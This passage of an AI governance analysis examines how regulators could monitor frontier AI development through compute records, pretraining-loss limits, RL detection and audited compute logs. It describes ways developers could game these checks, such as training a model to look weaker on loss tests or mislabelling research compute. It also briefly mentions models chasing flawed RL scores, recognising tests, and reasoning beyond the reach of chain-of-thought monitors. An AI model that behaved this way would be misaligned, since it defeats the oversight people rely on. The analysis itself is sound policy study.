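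The public learned of the connection only after Composer 2 was released. On 20 March, the day after the release, Willison (2026) reproduced a message in which Moonshot responded to reports that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5 by congratulating Cursor on the launch. According to the message, Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI's hosted platform under a commercial agreement. So at least one other company knew about the project while it was under way, and a regulator could have required that company to report it.

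Hosting companies can provide useful information about developers who rent chips, but a developer with its own chips can download the same weights without telling anyone. A large company can also reuse its own base model. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the GPT-4o base and relied on post-training for 18 months of progress. Epoch AI thinks this is likely but not certain for o1. If the claim is right, a monitor waiting for a new pretraining run would have had no warning of any of these models.

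### What a FLOP count omits

In the distillation example, the student's own training took 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. If the teacher took 10^26 FLOP to train, the student's abilities depend on more than 500 times as much computation as a count of the student's training alone would include.

If a regulator added the teacher's training compute to every student's total, it would count the same run repeatedly, because one teacher can train many students. Requiring developers to name the teacher would be simpler. Meta, for instance, said that it had distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. A regulator that had already assessed Behemoth would then know roughly what to expect from the smaller models.

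This is harder when the teacher model belongs to a competitor. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. If each was 2,000 tokens long, fine-tuning a model with 32 billion active parameters on all of them would take about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, or three and a half hours on 1,000 H100s. Chip monitoring is unlikely to detect a job that small, but Anthropic could detect the extraction because the requests went through its own service.

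Synthetic data leaves a smaller gap, about 25% of pretraining compute even in the extreme case of phi-4. The teacher model again matters more than the amount of data, because phi-4's data came from GPT-4o, a stronger model. Developers also use models to filter data and write tasks. Moonshot had models produce whole training environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. A count based on text generation may not include that work.

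Current compute counts also leave out reward models. Building one may take millions of generated answers, and the finished reward model must then process the rollouts. If it is as large as the model being trained, with N parameters, this takes another 2 × N FLOP per token, a quarter more than the 8 × N FLOP used to generate the rollout and train on it. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

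Developers usually throw rollouts away after each update. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) instead treats them as a record of what the model has learned. If a second developer could train on such a record, it might reproduce much of the result of a compute-intensive RL run using only the compute needed for fine-tuning, and its FLOP count would not include the original run.

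Leaving out the compute used for synthetic data and reward models would typically change a model's compute total by some tens of per cent. A threshold meant to separate models that differ by a factor of ten can tolerate errors of that size, but not the larger error from omitting the compute used to train a teacher model.

### Small fine-tunes and frontier-scale RL

Small fine-tunes are a poor target for monitoring. Anyone with published weights and a few dozen chips can run one, and it looks like any other small computing job. A two-hour run on 64 H100s would end before a regulator could act on an alert. A fine-tuned model's capabilities depend mostly on the weights it starts from, so regulators have a better chance if they act before a developer publishes those weights.

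Frontier-scale RL is a more realistic target. It uses tens of millions of chip-hours, far too many to hide among small jobs, and a leading company could hardly give it up while its competitors continue. Companies further behind depend on it less, because distilling a model that has already been through RL may be a substitute that takes much less compute.

How easily a monitor can detect RL depends on who owns the chips. A hosting company that installs new parameters after every update knows that its customer is doing RL, and know-your-customer rules could require the host to report it. A company that generates rollouts on its own chips, alongside its customer traffic, can truthfully describe most of the work as inference. A monitor would need records of what each group of chips was used for and a way to check them.

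An RL run also gives regulators less warning than its length suggests. RL usually starts from a model that already works, and a developer can stop after any update and use the result, whereas a half-finished pretraining run leaves a base model that still needs post-training. AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol less than two days into its 40-day training run. A regulator who wants to test a model before anyone uses it would therefore have to request intermediate versions during the run, including versions that only the developer's staff can use.

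## Whether pretraining or post-training limits capability

Every RL run on a language model starts from a base model, and researchers disagree about how far the base model limits the result. In his November 2026 article for OpenAI, Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's capabilities, while prompting, fine-tuning and RL draw out what is already there. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that a developer could build a superhuman AI researcher from an existing base model by post-training alone, and that this system could then probably build still smarter ones.

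A monitor who accepts Pachocki's view would concentrate on large pretraining runs, which are easier to detect than RL. If Larsen and colleagues are right, that monitor could record every new pretraining run in the world and still get no warning of the most important model.

### Pretraining loss and OpenAI's figures

Much of the argument is about pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. For each token in a test text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, its loss on them would be:

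(0.105 + 0.693 + 2.303) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.03

A model that predicted every token correctly with certainty would have a loss of zero. OpenAI's test text is a part of its own codebase that it keeps out of training. The third column below converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigned to the correct token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Capability that Pachocki associates with it |
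|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Small differences in loss add up over a text. Lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a typical 100-token passage about three million times more probable in the model's estimate.

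Pachocki bases his case on how long loss has remained a useful measure. Benchmarks designed for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely useless by GPT-4 because models had reached the top scores, but loss kept falling, and new kinds of ability kept appearing as it fell. He says nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which loss, and he expects the abilities that appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 to be just as hard to predict.

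He therefore proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until they reach a concrete safety milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

Historically, pretraining loss and capability improved together, but this can't show that one caused the other. thezvi makes this point about the mathematics results, arguing that nearly everything about AI models improves over time, so any two measures of progress will be correlated. Pachocki himself lists advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his measure. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without changing its pretraining loss.

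### Gains at the same loss

The best-known example of a capability advance from post-training is OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. In 2025 Epoch AI compared it with GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. GPT-4o answered 48% correctly, and o1 at its high reasoning setting answered 77%. Epoch estimates that o1's reasoning training took little compute compared with pretraining. The comparison depends on Epoch's guess that OpenAI built o1 on the GPT-4o base. The high setting also lets the model use more compute on each question, so training was not the only difference.

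Kaplan replied to Pachocki on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December 2026. He calls loss an excellent research tool but says a limit based on it has drawbacks that a complete pacing regime would need to mitigate. IT之家 reports that he compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single number.

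| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

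The near-identical losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 also fit SemiAnalysis's claim that OpenAI reused one base model for all three. They don't prove it, since different base models can have the same loss.

These figures are strong evidence against using loss as the only limit, but weaker evidence that pretraining has stopped mattering. GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o without being a reasoning model, so better pretraining raised the score too. That improvement took another tenfold scale-up of pretraining, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. The table also doesn't show how strong GPT-4.5 would have become with the RL that o3 received. And all four losses lie between 0.876 and 0.904, well above 0.8, the level below which Pachocki says the transformative capabilities appeared.

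Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that capability began to rise faster at about the time reasoning models arrived. The acceleration is hard to attribute to RL alone, because within a few months developers used more RL and their models began producing reasoning tokens and using more compute to answer each question. One of Epoch's four measures, based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch suggests that recent RL training has not concentrated on tasks like this. If that is the reason, RL has raised ability mainly on the kinds of task that developers chose to train.

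### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers also disagree about whether RL teaches a base model to do new things or makes it do reliably what it previously did only occasionally. Suppose a base model solves a certain kind of problem in 5% of attempts, so that it has a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts. If RL raises the success rate to 60%, Pachocki could fairly say that the model had the ability before RL.

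Reliability can matter as much as a new ability when the concern is misuse or loss of control. An agent that must complete 20 steps in a row and gets each one right 90% of the time finishes 12% of its tasks. At 99% per step, it finishes 82%. A monitor who discounted RL because it only improves reliability would miss this change.

Pretraining also affects how much RL can achieve, because the common method of RL learns nothing from a group of attempts at the same task if they all fail. If the model makes eight attempts at each task, the chance that a group contains at least one success is:

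1 − (1 − p)^8

If p, the success rate of a single attempt, is 10%, then 57% of groups contain a success. This falls to 8% when p is 1%, and to less than 0.1% when p is 0.01%, where almost all of the compute for rollouts produces no learning. A better base model can raise p on hard tasks from 0.01% to 1% or 10%, which makes RL on those tasks practical. A developer can also raise p without new pretraining, by starting with easier tasks or giving credit for partial solutions.

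This evidence gives some support to both positions. The base model determines which tasks a developer can start training on, and RL can then extend the range step by step. AlphaGo Zero needed no pretraining, but Go has exact rules, practice games that take little compute, and a clear winner, while a research project has none of these.

It is uncertain how far RL can improve a fixed base model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes an RL method that gives "long, log-linear performance improvement" in a model with one trillion parameters. Log-linear means that each tenfold increase in compute, for example, adds about the same number of points to the score. If the first tenfold increase adds five points, adding another five takes a hundred times the original compute. This kind of improvement has no fixed ceiling below the benchmark's maximum score, but the compute needed for each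 gain grows so quickly that at some point training a better base model takes less.

Developers could test this disagreement by applying the same RL method and amount of compute to several base models with different losses. If the final scores stayed far apart however much RL each model received, pretraining would be the limit. If the weaker base models caught up with a modest amount of extra RL, Larsen and colleagues would be closer to the truth. Cursor's work on Kimi K2.5 doesn't test this, because Cursor used one base model and combined RL with further pretraining.

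### The flat years and the drop of 2026

OpenAI's chart covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

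Capability rose a great deal during the slow years, which critics can cite as proof that OpenAI didn't need better pretraining. Pachocki can answer that loss dropped in 2026 and the results in mathematics and cybersecurity followed.

Both readings depend on why the loss stayed nearly flat. In January 2025, Caputo wrote of growing evidence that the pretraining approach might be "hitting a wall". Later that year, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gave an explanation that suggests a less permanent limit. In it, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Continuing the earlier trend would have required a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP, which he thought would occupy at least 200,000 of them and probably more. OpenAI also needed its chips for customers and experiments, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute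 into performance. By Epoch's estimate, GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

On this account, OpenAI postponed better pretraining because RL was a better use of scarce chips. If so, OpenAI's flat years show that post-training can replace pretraining for a time, but they don't show for how long. This evidence also comes from only one company, and SemiAnalysis says Anthropic, xAI and especially Google made significant gains from larger pretraining while OpenAI did not.

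The sudden change in 2026 may also have an ordinary explanation. Replying to METR, the LessWrong user gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply all that research and use much larger clusters within a few months. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation should have to explain the change better.

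OpenAI's account is similar. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a smaller extent to automation. He adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

To plan, a monitor would need to know which explanation is right. If loss keeps falling at 0.156 a year, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 in about five to six months. At the rate of the earlier years, it would take about three years. Nine months of data from one developer isn't enough to distinguish a company catching up after a long delay, which should eventually slow down, from one whose models increasingly improve their successors, which might not.

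Part of the bend might come from the measurement. According to thezvi, Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that the test set is small. thezvi doubts that this explains the result, but he also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens).

Changing the tokenizer can change a model's loss per token even if the model predicts text equally well. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a 1,000-byte file into 300 tokens and a model predicts them with an average loss of 0.90, for a total loss of 270. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 270 tokens, an equally good model has an average loss of 1.00. Left uncorrected, such a change would hide some of the real progress made during the flat years.

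### Comparing and cheating

These problems get worse when a monitor compares models from different companies. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, suggests dividing the loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens. In the example, this gives both models the same result, about 0.39 bits per byte. In a direct comparison quoted by thezvi, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data, with OpenAI's permission, and got 0.819, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies use the same tokenizer, and Suleyman calls the access to OpenAI's test set a special case.

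Training data is harder to correct for. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. This gave noisier results than comparing their loss on a fixed text, but loss would have favored models trained on similar text. Over the period, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

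Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10^26, so the proportions may differ at the frontier. But if data accounts for so much of progress, loss has a serious weakness as a measure, because it depends on which data the developer chose. A model with more code in its training mix would probably do better on OpenAI's codebase without being better at chemistry or law.

The lowest possible loss is also unknown. Nobody can predict every token of a program, because programmers make arbitrary choices, such as what to name a variable. If the lowest possible loss is 0.6, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than a third of the avoidable loss. If it is 0.3, the same fall removes about an eighth. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the lowest possible loss. A schedule of limits with equal steps in loss would therefore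 allow larger and larger jumps in capability.

These problems arise even when everyone is honest. A company under a limit would also have a reason to make its loss look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a highly capable model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite and no limit on low losses would apply to it.

An auditor would notice that trick, but a milder version could still have a large effect. Suppose a developer trains a model with a loss of 0.76 to give the correct token a probability of only one in a million in 1% of cases:

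0.99 × 0.76 + 0.01 × 13.8 ≈ 0.89

The model now appears weaker than GPT-4.5 but has lost little of its ability. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training algorithms and datasets, and give a suspect model a short round of extra training to recover any ability the developer has hidden. They expect auditors to catch the crudest cheating. They are less sure about legitimate changes that have the same effect, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once or replacing the tokenizer.

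IT之家 reports that Kaplan shares the worry about manipulation and also worries about safety, because a limit on pretraining alone might push developers towards more RL. A badly designed scoring procedure in RL can teach a model to chase the score or behave in other unintended ways. Anthropic's automated misalignment scores, where lower is better, fell as its pretrained models grew, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan acknowledges that the larger models may score lower simply because they are better at recognising a test. He also concedes part of Pachocki's case, because stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning internally, where a chain-of-thought monitor can't read it.

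### Progress stored up behind a limit

A limit on loss would stop a developer from training better base models, but its researchers could keep finding better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting stock of unused improvements an overhang. A developer that left the agreement, or waited for it to end, could apply all of these improvements at once.

The size of the jump follows from a definition in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*:

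effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

The efficiency gain is the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Barnett's lowest estimate of this gain is threefold a year, and pretraining compute was growing about fourfold a year according to Epoch AI's 2025 figures. If both trends continued during a one-year limit, the first run afterwards would have about 12 times the effective compute of the last run before it.

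Without a limit, the developer might have made the same progress over several models, and outsiders could have tested each one instead of facing a single large step. gw's account of 2026 describes something similar happening by accident, when OpenAI accumulated two years of research that it could not use and its models' loss then fell quickly. The account may be wrong, but it illustrates what the end of a limit might look like.

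An overhang is also a security risk. A rival can steal or copy a better training method much more easily than a data centre, and a competitor outside the agreement could use it immediately. Chip registers and power meters would not detect the theft, the copying or the use.

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal. An overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and a regulator could lift the limit gradually or not at all. Nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. For instance, a company that moves chips away from capability research can later move them back. They would prefer to restrict algorithmic progress in pretraining as well, and they want a third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki's article doesn't mention.

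They also point out that Pachocki's version would create slightly less overhang than a limit on general capability, because post-training could continue. But for anyone who thinks existing base models are good enough, allowing post-training is the proposal's main weakness.

### Monitoring under each view

If pretraining limits capability, a monitor should try to learn of every large pretraining run while it is under way. Once a base model exists, post-training needs less time and fewer distinctive facilities, and in Pachocki's view the dangerous capability is already in the weights. Chip-hour records and power meters can show that a large run has begun, but not how capable the model will be. Better training methods also make the amount of compute less informative about capability every year.

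A loss test could fill that gap with little compute. Running a model with 100 billion active parameters over 100 million tokens takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or 14 chip-hours on H100s, compared with 69 million chip-hours for the 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example. An auditor could repeat the test on copies of the model saved during training and ask the developer to stop if the loss approached the limit. But because outside sensors cannot measure loss, the auditor would need supervised access to the weights. The auditor would also need a test text that the developer had never seen.

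The timing of runs would also need checking. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would begin its next pretraining run in January instead of November, a delay of six weeks or more. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the run begin. Records from a cloud provider or a power meter could show whether a large run began before January, but not whether Anthropic had planned one for November.

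If existing base models are good enough, a monitor has to start with the models rather than with training runs. A regulator could keep a list of companies whose base models have a loss below some level and require them to report large RL runs on those models. Using loss to decide whom to watch is less demanding than using it as a limit. A company could still cheat on the loss test, and the list would be of little use once somebody published the weights of a strong base model.

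Kaplan's alternatives, as IT之家 reports them, don't require choosing a stage to monitor. He recommends measuring capability after post-training, testing directly whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking how much AI speeds up research, and placing outside auditors at the companies. He would also have companies wait before using a new frontier model to develop its successor. These measures would catch a dangerous model whichever stage made it dangerous. Their disadvantage is timing, because a benchmark can only measure a model that already exists, and by then its developer may have started using it.

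Someone who has to decide before the evidence improves can compare the two possible mistakes. If a monitor watches only pretraining and the critics are right, a developer can reach the dangerous capability from an existing base model without being detected. If a monitor watches only frontier-scale RL and Pachocki is right, the monitor will usually still get a late warning, because the developer will usually post-train the new model before using it. On the largest clusters, that warning might give only a few days' notice, and it depends on distinguishing rollouts from customer traffic, which outsiders can't yet do without the operator's help.

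## Monitoring all research computing

A monitor who can't predict whether pretraining or post-training will produce the next dangerous model could watch all of a developer's research computing. Better models also come from small experiments, from training data that other models write and filter, and from AI agents that write code and start experiments themselves. A monitor who looks only for large pretraining or RL runs would miss all of this.

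Barnett is most concerned about agents that can automate AI research, because they could use inference alone to find more efficient training methods. Regular interviews with researchers, one way of enforcing limits on research, would then be far less effective because humans would no longer do most of the work.

### How developers divide their compute

The final training runs that produce released models account for a small part of research spending. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on research computing with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Those runs accounted for 9.6% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies, spent $141 million and $216 million, of which final runs made up 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research, and unreleased models.

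The training costs are rough, because Denain and Wu had to assume chip prices and efficiency. About 40% of MiniMax's total comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%. The figures also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably make up a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

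A developer also has to divide its chips between research and serving customers. The table shows how several companies split their compute. "Research" covers everything from experiments to final training runs.

| Company and period | Research | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% | About 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66% | At most 34% |
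| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 79% | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95% | 5% |

The OpenAI figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which also reports that research took a larger share in 2024. The 2025 shares for MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic are calculated from dollar amounts that Epoch AI collected. The amounts for the two Chinese companies come from stock-market filings, while Anthropic's come from press reports and are less certain.

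Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that $2.38 billion of this went to serving paying customers and at most an estimated $640 million to free use. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research, and running Claude inside the company. Outsiders cannot check this split because Anthropic treats its compute as a shared pool and does not disclose how it divides the cost.

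Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that the research half of OpenAI's compute came to about 900,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. At the 40% efficiency of the earlier examples, that many H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in just over three days. If final runs still took about a tenth of research spending, they accounted for about 5% of OpenAI's total compute spending.

Frontier companies need the other 45% to find out which ideas work. Followers can avoid some of this work by reading publications, studying a competitor's model, or training on its output. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

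### Logging and publishing the shares

Dean and Larsen want to slow AI progress by having companies move compute from capabilities research to serving customers. To show that a company has done this, they propose the following steps:

1. **Log every workload.** The company keeps a database of all its computing, measured in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour). Each research job has links to the AI agent that started it, if there was one, and to any further jobs or agents that it started. Each inference entry records whether the output feeds into training.
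2. **Classify the work.** The company converts its different chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and adds up the hours. AI classifiers and staff decide which jobs count as capabilities work. The company separately estimates idle compute, which includes spare machines, breakdowns, and new racks not yet in use.
3. **Publish the shares.** Every two weeks, for example, the company reports how it divided its compute, how it made the estimate, and how large the error might be. It also describes about 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used.
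4. **Have an auditor check the report.** The auditor comes from outside the company, and the report includes any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two invented disclosures. Capabilities research takes 66% of the company's compute in the disclosure without pacing. In the one with pacing, it takes 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. These numbers are examples of what a report might look like, not forecasts.

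A more detailed example assigns 64% of compute to capabilities research, 19% to customers, 4% to classifiers that check for misuse, 4% to other research and 7% to idle chips. The remaining 2% is customer inference that the company later trains on. This and the 64% add up to 66%, which happens to match the minimum research share in Anthropic's filing. But Anthropic's figure also includes internal work that Dean and Larsen would not count as capabilities research.

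A limit on this share would cover post-training and experiments as well as pretraining. A limit on pretraining loss would not, and Larsen and colleagues consider it useful but weaker than other pacing proposals. But limiting the share would not limit the absolute amount of research computing. Cutting the share from 66% to 20% reduces the compute for capabilities research by a factor of 3.3 if the company's total stays the same. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, capabilities research would be back to its original amount of compute after about ten months, even at a 20% share. A regulator who wanted a longer slowdown would have to keep lowering the share or limit GPU-hours directly.

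Even 20% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 350,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about eight days. A company under the limit could therefore still train a large model, although it would have fewer chips left for experiments and post-training.

Fist and colleagues would also shift resources away from the riskiest research, but only after automated AI research passes a threshold for severe risk. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its disadvantages. Preparing the logs and audits would be useful on either timetable, because a government would have to learn how companies use their chips before it needed a reduction.

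### What counts as capabilities research

Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains with compute it has labelled as something else. This broad definition makes mislabelling harder to excuse, but it could discourage some safety research. For example, a company at its 20% limit might want to test a method that makes models both more honest and better at following instructions. If the test counts as capabilities work, the company has to give up another experiment to run it.

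*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) considers the same problem for rules based on a model's development cost or compute. It aims to count these in a way that is practical and hard to game, without discouraging companies from managing risk.

An earlier proposal, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, would largely avoid the need to classify research. It suggests requiring a company to use at least 70% of its compute for customers and 25% for safety research whose results and code it publishes, leaving 5% for everything else. The auditor would check that the company had published the work, rather than decide whether it was about safety. A company that used the safety share for capabilities research would bear the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors.

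One disadvantage of publication is that a company might run safety experiments on older code to avoid revealing its best methods, which would make the results less relevant to its newest models. The AI Futures Project would let companies withhold details such as model architecture, and would start with a safety minimum of perhaps 5%, low enough to be acceptable even if all of it went to capabilities. In modelling the full proposal, it assumes that the published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, doubling the effect of the 5% that companies could openly use for capabilities.

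The 30 random project descriptions in Dean and Larsen's scheme would help to expose systematic mislabelling. If 10% of the compute that a company labelled as non-capabilities went to capabilities work, a report would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project. At 2%, the chance would be 45%, but a year of fortnightly reports would almost certainly include one. The project would still be hard to recognise, because a company that mislabels its work can also describe it misleadingly.

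### Checking the developer's log

The most obvious objection to the proposal is that the developer writes the log. Dean and Larsen agree that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real limit would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This is their own estimate, and it applies only if those measures are in place and work as intended, so it does not cover a company that only publishes its log totals.

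An error of 6% would be small enough to confirm that capabilities research had fallen from 66% to roughly 20%, but it might still hide a large training run. If the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, it would have amounted to about 105,000 H100-equivalents at OpenAI at the end of 2025, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in four weeks. To rule out such a run, an auditor would have to combine the log with the power and network checks used to detect large training runs.

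If a company has to log all of its chips' time, an auditor who knows how many chips it has can check whether the total adds up. A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million GPU-hours to account for every two weeks, and leaving a job out of the log creates a gap. To hide the job, the company has to give it a false label, such as idle time or customer inference. The auditor can compare claimed idle time with the electricity bill, but false claims about inference are harder to check.

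A company's total would not include computing done outside the company. Dean and Larsen are especially worried that companies could use outside computing or mislabel research, and recommend that companies explicitly state that they do neither. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a second firm that generates synthetic data or RL rollouts and sends back the results. It proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from their own customers. Auditors with nearly as much access as employees could look for violations, and protected whistleblowers could report them.

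Even an honest company might be unsure which chips to count. Cloud partners sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services. Epoch AI found that Anthropic pays for the compute these services use, while OpenAI did not pay for the equivalent compute before 2026. Epoch estimates that this difference may change its figures for the two companies by 10% to 25%. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 25,000 of them, or 25%, for capabilities research, which is above a 20% limit. If the rules also count 25,000 chips that a cloud partner uses to serve the developer's model, the research share falls to 20%, although the amount of research is the same.

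Dean and Larsen want legal consequences for false reports. A company could first include its disclosures in the safety framework required by California's SB 53, then move them to financial reports or a regulatory system with stronger penalties. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully before publishing them. It would be less effective against a conspiracy the company's leaders did not know about.

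The audit would also be intrusive. The company would publish only the shares and a few project descriptions, but the auditor would need access to a log of every job, with its code and datasets. A competitor who stole these records could see which ideas the company had tried and which had failed, and so avoid much of the experimentation that takes up most research spending.

Dean and Larsen's log includes transcripts of customer conversations, except where the company has promised not to retain the customer's data. For these accounts, an auditor would see which model the customer used and how many tokens the model processed, but not what the model did, so a company could try to hide its own research in such an account. Keeping the transcripts would let the auditor check for this, but it would break the promise to customers.

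Rival governments could use network taps and repeated computation, as Cankaya proposes, instead of relying on the developer's own records. The auditing system would release only a report in an agreed format, so it could protect more secrets than an auditor who reads the logs. But the system is still only a design, whereas companies could begin logging with software they control.

### Training on a model's better answers

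A complete log would be most useful for a kind of progress that mainly consists of inference. Ord describes how a developer could repeatedly improve a model in three steps:

1. Let the current model use extra computation on each problem, for example by reasoning for longer, so that its answers are better than usual.
2. Train a successor to give answers of similar quality without the extra computation.
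3. Give the successor extra computation and begin again.

Ord calls this iterated distillation and amplification. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. In each round, it played 25,000 games against itself, using its neural network thousands of times to search through possible moves. Training then adjusted the network to predict which moves the search had chosen and who would win. It played 29 million games in total, so Ord calculates that it went through about 1,160 rounds. By the end, the network had a rating of 3,055 without any search, which is professional level. With search, it reached 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players.

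The following invented example shows what a round might look like for a language model. Suppose that the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning on each of 10 million problems. The developer then trains the successor only on the final answers, which are 1,000 tokens long:

Generating the reasoning: 2 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^23 FLOP

Training the successor: 6 × 10^11 × 10^10 = 6 × 10^21 FLOP

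On 30,000 H100s, generation would take about 19 hours at 10% of peak speed, and training would take eight minutes at 40% of peak. The developer could complete about 18 rounds in two weeks, using less than 4% of 10^26 FLOP. A monitor looking for a large pretraining run would not find one, because the successor can be the existing model with a little more training. Most of the electricity recorded by a power meter on the building would be used for inference.

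Ord notes that the EU's AI Act counts inference used during training towards its compute threshold, but requires oversight only when a company puts the model on the EU market. A company could therefore make its internal models much more capable without releasing them and without outsiders knowing.

Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, the generated reasoning would count as capabilities compute, because it feeds into training. But if the company reported every two weeks, it might finish 18 rounds before the first report. The report would also show only how many GPU-hours the company had used, not how much the model had improved. Ord recommends that companies disclose their systems' current capabilities and their near-term plans for improving them.

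It is unclear how well the cycle works outside games. Ord warns that improvement might stop quickly, require a larger model at each step, or take too many rounds. The cycle might also work only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer. When he wrote in October 2025, no developer was known to have used the full cycle successfully on language models, although OpenAI had reportedly used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3.

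Developers can also use the improved answers to pretrain a new base model. This would again require large training runs, which a monitor can detect more easily. Repeatedly improving an existing model is therefore the more serious problem for a monitor who watches only large runs.

### Monitoring a model in use

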